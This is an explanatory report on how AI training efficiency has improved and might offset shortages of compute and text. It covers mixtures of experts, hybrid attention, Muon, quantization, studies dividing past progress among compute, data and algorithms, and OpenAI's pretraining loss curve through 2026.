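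Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems in unfamiliar environments, and 99 percent when different software connected it to the test. The test's organisers found that the model wrote compact symbolic notes about each environment as it worked. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this a vindication of his view, but doubts that the ability is robust and expects trouble with open-ended tasks.

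The result supports his view that symbolic models are useful, but is weaker evidence that they require a new kind of network, because little is known about how Astra works internally. It also shows that a system can work out new rules during a task, which is part of what critics thought fixed parameters would prevent.

### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The total parameters include every expert, while the active parameters are only those that process a given token. By the 6ND rule, *DeepSeek-V4*'s larger model took about

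6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10^25 FLOP

to pretrain. A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, would have taken 33 times as much compute at the same total size. The figures below come from DeepSeek, *Kimi K2* (2025) and Kimi's description of K3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
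| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

The real saving is smaller than 33-fold, because a dense model of the same total size would perform better. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a mixture of experts with a dense model meant to match its performance. The mixture had 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, the dense model had 6.1 billion, and both were trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute, but takes almost three times as much memory to store. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) found a smaller advantage, with mixtures outperforming dense models that had three times as many active parameters.

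Mixture-of-experts models save compute, but they can make a text shortage worse. Tian and colleagues found that, for a given compute budget, the optimal mixture-of-experts model uses fewer operations per token than the optimal dense model and trains on more text. At 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the largest budget they used to fit this relationship, their formulas give 1.6 times as many training tokens as for the dense model.

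Repeating data also harms mixtures more than dense models. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared dense models and mixtures with the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion. They held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were distinct. Eight repetitions did little harm to the smallest dense models, while the matching mixtures got noticeably worse at four. By 32 repetitions, the mixtures had gone from doing better than the dense models to doing worse.

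The harm depended on total parameters, because experts that are idle for one token can still memorize others. The router's assignment of tokens to experts also stabilized early in training, so each expert kept training on much the same small part of the text. Strong dropout kept the mixtures ahead of dense models even after 64 repetitions, though no method matched training on fresh text. A frontier mixture trained on its text eight times, as in the hypothetical run described earlier, would probably need such regularization.

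*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) reports that small mixtures of experts need fewer training samples than dense models. But it compared models with the same total number of parameters, while the mixtures that Jha and colleagues tested were much larger overall than the dense models. Experts also don't seem to provide the data savings of an ensemble. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a Stanford paper, reports that training ten models jointly instead of separately gave a loss only 0.02 lower than that of a single model.

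### Cheaper attention

Linear attention replaces the growing KV cache with a matrix of fixed size, called the state. Olmo Hybrid uses a version called Gated DeltaNet, which updates its state S after each token:

S_new = α·S_old·(I − 2β·k·kᵀ) + v·kᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged when multiplied by it. The factor α, between 0 and 1, makes old information fade. The bracket changes whatever the layer had stored under the same key. A β of 0.5 erases the old entry, and a β near 1 reverses its sign, which helps the layer follow something that switches back and forth. The last term writes the new value. To look something up, the layer multiplies S by the current token's query.

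This state takes about one megabyte per layer regardless of text length, 485 times less than the half-gigabyte cache. Computation grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square. State-space layers such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size state. But a fixed state can't hold every detail of a long document, so these layers are worse at copying text and finding exact facts.

Hybrids keep some full-attention layers to make up for this. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that hybrids matched or beat full attention at retrieval. In its fitted curves, hybrids also reach a lower loss for the same training compute, even with seven linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how to convert a finished transformer into a hybrid by choosing which layers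 keep full attention and then training the network further.

Merrill and colleagues ran the largest closely matched comparison, training a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens with settings close to those of Olmo 3, an existing transformer. Three of every four layers in the hybrid used Gated DeltaNet. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49 percent fewer. After pretraining, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on maths (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). After further training on selected data, it scored slightly higher on both.

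This is a saving in text as well as compute. The team also trained smaller models under matched conditions and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each design with the same exponents. The constant B, which sets the penalty for limited text, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With β = 0.22, a transformer needs

(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as much text for the same penalty. Another version of the fit predicts savings of 1.3 times for a 1-billion-parameter model and 1.9 times for one with 70 billion. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a hybrid can represent more kinds of computation, such as following variables through a program, and so learns more of the separate skills that text requires from the same number of examples.

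The projections are uncertain. At 10^22 FLOP, the predicted difference in loss is −0.042, with a 95 percent interval from −0.14 to +0.06. The fitted curves also suggest that transformers make better use of their parameters when training text is very plentiful, so the hybrid's advantage could shrink in heavily overtrained models.

DeepSeek instead used sparse attention. Some layers in DeepSeek-V4 compress neighbouring cache entries into one, then attend only to the most relevant compressed entries and to the most recent tokens in full. Other layers compress the cache much more heavily and attend to all the compressed entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a cache 10 percent of the size, although it has more active parameters. Part of the saving comes from lower numerical precision. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*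 (2026) describes further compression to make long-running agents cheaper to run.

These comparisons show greater efficiency when running a model. More efficient attention also saves compute when a model trains on long texts or generates long attempts during RL, but it doesn't by itself reduce the amount of text needed for pretraining.

### Reusing layers

A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times. This gives it the depth of a larger network without storing more parameters, but each pass through the block takes as much computation as running the same number of separate layers.

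Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this trade-off in 116 training runs. They replaced N in the Chinchilla formula with

N_eff = N_once + r^φ·N_rec

where N_once counts the parameters used once per token, N_rec counts those in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, a repeated layer would be as good as a new one. The fit gave 0.46, so four passes make the block worth only 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 times its parameter count. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but cost as much to train as one with a billion. A change to the connections between passes raised φ to 0.65, which is better but still less than break-even.

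Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of looping also has a ceiling. Their formula, fitted to runs with at most eight passes, predicted the loss at 16 passes well, while formulas without a ceiling predicted too low a loss. Looping works better in a mixture-of-experts model, because the router can choose different experts on each pass. In runs on trillions of tokens, a looped mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion total parameters matched an unlooped one with 2.9 billion on reasoning tests, using the same training compute. The looped model needed more computation to generate text, so it mainly saved the memory used to store parameters.

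*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* tests another way to reuse layers. The network feeds the top layer's output for each token into the input for the next token. This uses about 20 to 27 percent more compute per token in training, but almost no extra compute when generating text. At a fixed model size, the method needed up to 48 percent less compute and 47 percent less distinct text.

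However, those gains depended on plenty of text for each parameter. With 12.5 distinct tokens per parameter and a budget of two epochs, feedback needed 8 percent more compute than ordinary training. If the developer can choose the model's size, the fitted law predicts that a slightly larger ordinary transformer would reach a loss 0.006 to 0.012 lower with the same compute and text. Latent feedback is therefore mainly useful for improving a model that has to stay small.

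### Learning after deployment

A model with a long context can learn within a conversation by keeping its notes, mistakes and corrections in the text. Linear attention does something similar by rewriting its state after each token. Both leave the parameters unchanged, so the model starts the next conversation from the same point unless someone saves the notes.

The direct alternative is to keep training the model on what it encounters. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, compared with 2N for reading it, so learning from a conversation would roughly triple the computation. Each user's copy of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model would also take up 0.8 terabytes at four bits per parameter, so a developer would more likely store a small set of changes for each user.

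Forgetting is a harder problem. When Liew and colleagues trained small models on text and then on captioned images, the models became much worse at predicting text. A deployed model trained only on recent conversations could lose older abilities in the same way. Mixing in old training text should help, but every update would then take more compute. DeepSeek-V4 describes online learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data, only as something its long context might help researchers explore.

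If continual learning worked, it could ease a shortage of training text by letting models learn from the results of their own work. It would need safeguards to keep models from learning errors, since most everyday tasks have no reliable automatic check.

### Better optimizers and weak baselines

The optimizer is the algorithm that uses a model's errors to adjust its parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, scales each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, with about equal strength in every direction. If the raw adjustment had strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions, Muon would change all three to about 1, so that a few dominant patterns don't outweigh the weaker ones.

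*Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer reached the same loss as AdamW with 48 to 52 percent of the compute, and that its advantage grew slightly with model size. After tuning each optimizer carefully, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

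Wen and colleagues attribute many of the larger claimed gains to unequal tuning. The best learning rate for one optimizer may be poor for another, so if a researcher tunes the new optimizer but leaves the old one at a standard setting, part of the measured gain comes from tuning. *Muon* scaled its adjustments so that both optimizers could share settings, which saves work but doesn't ensure that the settings are best for either. Similar problems affected other results. Strong weight decay removed most of the reported advantage of diffusion models, and better starting values removed the reported advantage of pre-pretraining.

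Later variants have recovered some of the gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) introduces a version of Muon that reached AdamW's loss 20 to 30 percent faster at 1.2 billion parameters, and its lead grew in longer runs. At 8 billion parameters, its loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's after 159 billion tokens, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

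An optimizer that needs fewer tokens doesn't always save training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on small language and vision models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data, but AdamW had the lower loss on language when training time was equal. Calculating Muon's updates took over half of that time. It would take a much smaller share of a frontier run, which updates the model's parameters only once per batch of many millions of tokens.

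Muon may also help large runs by making bigger batches practical. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that a hybrid mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion total parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached a lower loss than with AdamW while using twice the batch size. Bigger batches also ease the latency limit on very large runs. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon and had no sudden jumps in loss.

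### Lower precision and distillation

Storing each parameter with fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but they take about 1.4 terabytes at four bits. Rounding parameters this coarsely would normally make the model worse, so K3's developers simulated the rounding during the later stages of training to let the network adapt. DeepSeek also introduced four-bit expert parameters after pretraining.

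In both cases, the four-bit format saves memory when the model runs but doesn't reduce pretraining compute. It also doesn't necessarily make arithmetic faster. According to DeepSeek, current chips multiply four-bit by eight-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers, though future chips could do so about a third more efficiently. The memory saving is still valuable while memory is scarce.

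Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. DeepSeek-V4's developers first used RL to train separate specialist models as teachers in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The final model, the student, then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token closer to the specialists'. This gives the student guidance at every token, while RL may provide only one score for a whole answer.

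Distillation lets developers train a small model to a given level with much less compute, but someone has to train the teacher first. Like rewriting, it therefore helps the leading developer less than those who are catching up. Distilling several specialists or an ensemble into one model is an exception, because the student can learn from several teachers that are each better at something.

### How much time the savings buy

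The table converts the measured savings into years of growth, assuming that training compute grows fourfold and demand for text doubles each year. For example, a sevenfold saving in compute equals log 7/log 4 ≈ 1.4 years.

| Change | Compute growth it replaces | Delay to a text shortage | Effect on running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 3–7x less compute | 10–17 months | None, and about 8 months sooner if compute-optimal | Less computation, more memory |
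| Hybrid attention, 35–49% fewer tokens | 4–6 months | 7–12 months | Less memory for long texts |
| Muon and variants, 10–30% faster | 1–2 months | 2–5 months | None |
| Sparse attention | Not measured at equal loss | None shown | Less computation and memory for long texts |
| Looped layers | None | None shown | Less memory for parameters, more computation |
| Four-bit parameters after pretraining | None | None | A quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones |

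These figures come from particular models, and the gains probably can't simply be added together. For example, *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) reports that predicting concepts as well as tokens gives a 1.74-fold saving in compute over Olmo 3's design, but that saving might overlap with the saving from a hybrid architecture.

Leading open-weight developers have already adopted many of these methods. DeepSeek-V4 combines a mixture of experts, sparse attention and Muon, and Kimi K3 uses a hybrid instead of sparse attention. Kimi estimates that K3's new design, training methods and data together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which is equivalent to about eight months of compute growth. Developers that already use these methods would need new improvements to offset a shortage of chips or text.

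## Studies that divide past progress among compute, data and algorithms

Kimi's estimate that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2 covers only one upgrade at one company. Forecasters want a yearly rate for the whole field to show how much progress came from something other than bigger training runs. Published estimates range from under twofold to about 60-fold a year, largely because the studies measure different things.

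### How researchers infer efficiency from old models

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They collect models with known release dates, training compute and test results, work out how much improvement the extra compute should have produced, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra inputs don't explain. In the AI studies, the remainder includes everything the researchers did not account for, so "algorithmic" progress usually includes cleaner training data and may include training on a stronger model's answers.

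Efficiency gains are simple to calculate when two models have the same score. If one took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 and another took 10^24 in 2025, the compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year. But most pairs of models differ in both score and compute. Researchers then need a formula for how much the difference in compute alone would have changed the score, and any error in the formula carries over into the efficiency estimate.

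Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla law and replaced N and D with effective values that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the law on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on standard text datasets. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. The 90 percent interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold.

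Extending the central rate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it accounted for 58 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. But no pair of models in the dataset showed a gain close to 22,000-fold, because nobody in 2014 was training models large enough to make the comparison.

A more serious problem is that compute and methods improved together, so a fitted model can easily assign one's effect to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that correcting for this might cut the total gain about tenfold, which would lower the yearly rate to about 2.4-fold.

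### Faster estimates from recent benchmarks

In the 2025 paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking at families of models that share a training recipe. They wrote capability as

capability = k·log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

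e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

each year. With compute held fixed, capability would have risen by about 0.30 a year, a little over half of the 0.55 by which the frontier actually advanced.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give rates of fivefold and fourfold. Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold because its lower k implies that compute added less capability and better methods added more. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it, and they put the range at 1- to 50-fold. Tracking the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable models, gave a ninefold rate.

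The 2024 study measured only pretraining, whereas the frontier models in the 2025 study include reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after pretraining. The increase from threefold to sixfold therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up.

The training compute needed to match a level of capability that another model has already reached falls even faster. A December 2025 analysis estimated this rate for each level on a combined benchmark score by fitting a line through the models that successively set records for the least training compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the median across levels was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the analyst rounded to 60.

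One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove this result. Their developers had probably made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When the analyst removed both models, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic withdrew that claim but still considered the method unreliable, because the rates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The analyst's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

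Catch-up rates measure how quickly developers with less compute match an ability that a stronger model already has. These developers can train on the stronger model's output and know that the goal is achievable, so the 16- to 60-fold range is a poor guide to how far better methods could advance the frontier.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute far more of the progress at the frontier to compute. They divided the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, among compute, release period, developer and an unexplained remainder. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year. But compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance, and the compute used for the top models grew about 5,000-fold.

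That comparison oddly starts from Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the data, although OpenAI had released the much larger GPT-4 in the same period. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used only about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Mertens and colleagues found that methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold.

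### An experiment that separates data from models

All of these studies compare finished models that differ in many ways at once. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead trained their own models. They took an open recipe for building and training a model and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run.

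Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing loss would have been unfair because the models were trained on different text. They repeated runs from different random starting points because benchmark scores are noisier than loss.

The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 recipe was OLMo 2's, which had a better optimizer and many smaller changes. The 2025 datasets, such as UltraFineWeb, came from crawls of the whole web, with a trained classifier picking the pages most likely to improve a model.

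At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold, and six years of better models cut it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent: a simple sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two factors is therefore a reasonable approximation:

12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44

44^(1/6) ≈ 1.9

Efficiency improved about 1.9-fold a year, with data contributing 1.5-fold and models 1.2-fold. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, had already argued that most of the gains came from data, though Millidge also thought new architectures and optimizers such as Muon were starting to contribute more.

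The experiment mainly measured the quality of the data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, so even the 2019 dataset was large enough for a single epoch. A frontier developer would have used up OpenWebText almost at once, so the test greatly understates how much such a developer gained from the larger datasets of later years.

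Patel and Han describe a bias in the other direction, which could make the 12-fold gain much smaller at the frontier. Careful data selection helps a small model a lot because its capacity is limited, while a large model can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering would also leave a frontier developer with so little text that training would take dozens of epochs, and overtraining would increase that number. They also think that measuring progress by compute efficiency undervalues research on models, much of which made very large runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory.

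If data has been the main source of gains, a shortage of text threatens efficiency as well as dataset size, because developers can clean a fixed collection only so far. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They see no particular reason to expect it to fail, but if it adds little, they expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall. At their measured rates, efficiency growth would drop from 1.9-fold to 1.2-fold a year. With compute still growing fourfold a year, effective compute would grow 5-fold a year instead of 7.5-fold, about 20 percent slower on a logarithmic scale. Automated researchers might help, since they can compare datasets by trial and error.

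### Why the experimental rate is lower

| Source | Period | Measure | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks, small pretraining runs | 1.9x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss | 3x |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro, methods shared by developers | 3.5x |
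| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Many benchmarks combined, at the frontier | 6x |
| Catch-up analysis | 2023–2025 | Many benchmarks combined, at levels already reached | 16–60x |

Part of the gap arises because Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Their figure therefore leaves out the switch to that design, which the studies beginning in 2012 include. Patel and Han also used only public training methods and text, while companies keep many of their methods secret and pay experts to write training data.

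Post-training has added further gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. Combining that estimate with Patel and Han's result would raise the six-year gain from 44-fold to 440-fold, or about 2.8-fold a year.

A rough check on costs supports the lower rate for small models. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. A recent small model called nanochat matches it on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The post attributes about sixfold to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold works out to 1.9-fold a year, and the post's guess is that better data contributed the most. The agreement with Patel and Han is limited evidence, because both comparisons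 start from GPT-2, which was trained on text linked from Reddit.

The same post suggests that some of the higher figures count gains twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, the chips spend more time waiting for one another, and the company rewrites its software to restore the old rate of use. If it counts the new chips as compute growth and the rewrite as an efficiency gain, it counts the same improvement twice.

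### Gains that appear only in large runs

The size of Patel and Han's runs may matter most. Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time to measure how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than twofold. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, saved 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

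They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was typical for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. Balancing model size and training text as the Chinchilla paper recommended cut it another 3.7-fold at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

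The mathematics shows how an old invention can look like continuing progress. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) under the old design and as C^(−q) under the new one, with q larger than p. The compute saved by switching is then proportional to

C^(q/p − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 63 percent a year. That implies an exponent of about 0.35. If compute grew only twofold a year, the advantage would grow 27 percent, and if compute stopped growing, so would the advantage. None of this requires anybody to invent anything after the transformer.

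The measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers shows the same 63 percent yearly gain when compared with an LSTM, but no yearly gain when compared with an ordinary transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size.

If most efficiency gains work this way, a shortage of chips would slow the measured gains too. It could also slow the discovery of new methods, because a method that helps only in large runs shows little benefit in small tests.

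The evidence for such gains relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which would take about 10^17 FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter, and the 2023 figure is for runs using 130,000 times as much compute. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in exponents by 25 percent. But they did not test datasets, and their study stops in 2023. They report a 6.5-fold gap between their total and the 22,000-fold estimate, but that estimate covers only nine years. Extending it to the full eleven years, at one halving every eight months, would widen the gap to about 28-fold.

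Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is small when a company compares each model with the one before. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods give a 3.3-fold gain. At the 2025 budget, they would give a 2.5-fold gain. Only about a quarter of the yearly gain from new methods, on a logarithmic scale, therefore depends on the extra compute. The distortion is much larger in studies that compare today's models with designs from a decade ago.

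*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers might also adapt to a lasting limit on compute by developing methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes RL and other post-training.

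These models used less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, at least 25 times as much as most of the Claude models used. This gap is hard to reconcile with the claim that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, although the data of Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025.

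Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic may also be unusual, because its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A low figure for training also doesn't mean that finding the methods took little compute. Experiments use compute too, as Tadepalli (2026) stresses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

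### From past shares to future progress

Compute grew throughout the periods these studies cover, so they cannot show what happens to efficiency when compute stops growing. Forecasting the effects of a chip shortage requires that information. The studies' data are consistent with researchers finding every improvement even if the number of chips had stayed fixed, but also with most improvements requiring ever-larger runs. In the earlier worked example of a chip shortage, progress slows by 28 percent in the first case and by 50 percent in the second.

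Some past progress cannot be divided uniquely between algorithms and compute. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in a large one. A developer gets the 4-fold reduction only by both adopting the method and scaling up, so any split of the credit between method and compute is a matter of convention. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing common assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

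An average rate can also hide one-time gains. Developers can switch from LSTMs to transformers or correct the balance between parameters and training text only once. Moving from Reddit links to a carefully filtered crawl of the whole web is also largely a one-time gain. A threefold yearly average that includes such steps will continue only if researchers find others of similar size.

Companies could partly settle this question by training a model with their newest recipe and the amount of compute they used last year, then publishing its results alongside those of last year's model. Davidson asks them to release this kind of data. Repeating the test every year would show how much of the gain remains without larger training runs, though each new recipe would still depend partly on the compute used to develop it.

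## The record of frontier models from 2022 to 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Outsiders rarely see these figures, which can be used with benchmark scores from the same years to check whether a leading developer has been through a local slowdown. Except in one unusually large model, the loss barely improved for almost three years. OpenAI's models still became much more capable during that time, largely through reinforcement learning. In 2026, the loss began to fall quickly.

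### OpenAI's loss curve

After pretraining and before any RL, OpenAI measures each model's loss on held-out code from its own codebase. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that later methods mostly use what a model learned by predicting data, so better prediction is central to progress.

*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. A newer model has reached about 0.76. With losses measured in nats, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the newer model.

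Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

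The average decline of 0.022 a year combines an early drop with a long plateau. Most of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, barely improved on it, with a loss of about 0.904. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that even GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, differed little from GPT-4. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in February 2026.

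The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025. It had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. OpenAI could therefore reach a lower loss during the plateau, at least by training a larger, more expensive model.

The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of how unusual the plateau was. With the corrected constants, the part of the loss above the floor E shrinks as effective compute to the power −0.178 in balanced training. If the loss is L and falls by s a year, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

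e^(s/(0.178(L − E)))

Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, so the table tries three values. It takes L as 0.91 before 2026 and 0.80 in 2026.

| Assumed floor | Implied yearly growth in effective compute, 2022–2025 | Implied yearly growth, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1x | 3x |
| 0.3 | 1.2x | 6x |
| 0.6 | 1.5x | 80x |

The earlier worked example took 12-fold growth as normal. In every row, growth before 2026 was far below that. With a low floor, growth in 2026 was no faster than normal and stands out only because the preceding years were so slow. With a floor of 0.6, it was far faster than normal. The exponent comes from web text and may not fit code well, but the plateau looks abnormal under any reasonable exponent.

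Some of the plateau could also be measurement error. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If GPT-4o's tokenizer needed 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, its loss of 0.904 would equal 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

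### Why the loss began to fall again

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before Spud, the code name of a model that appeared around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing capacity that it had not yet put into a larger run.

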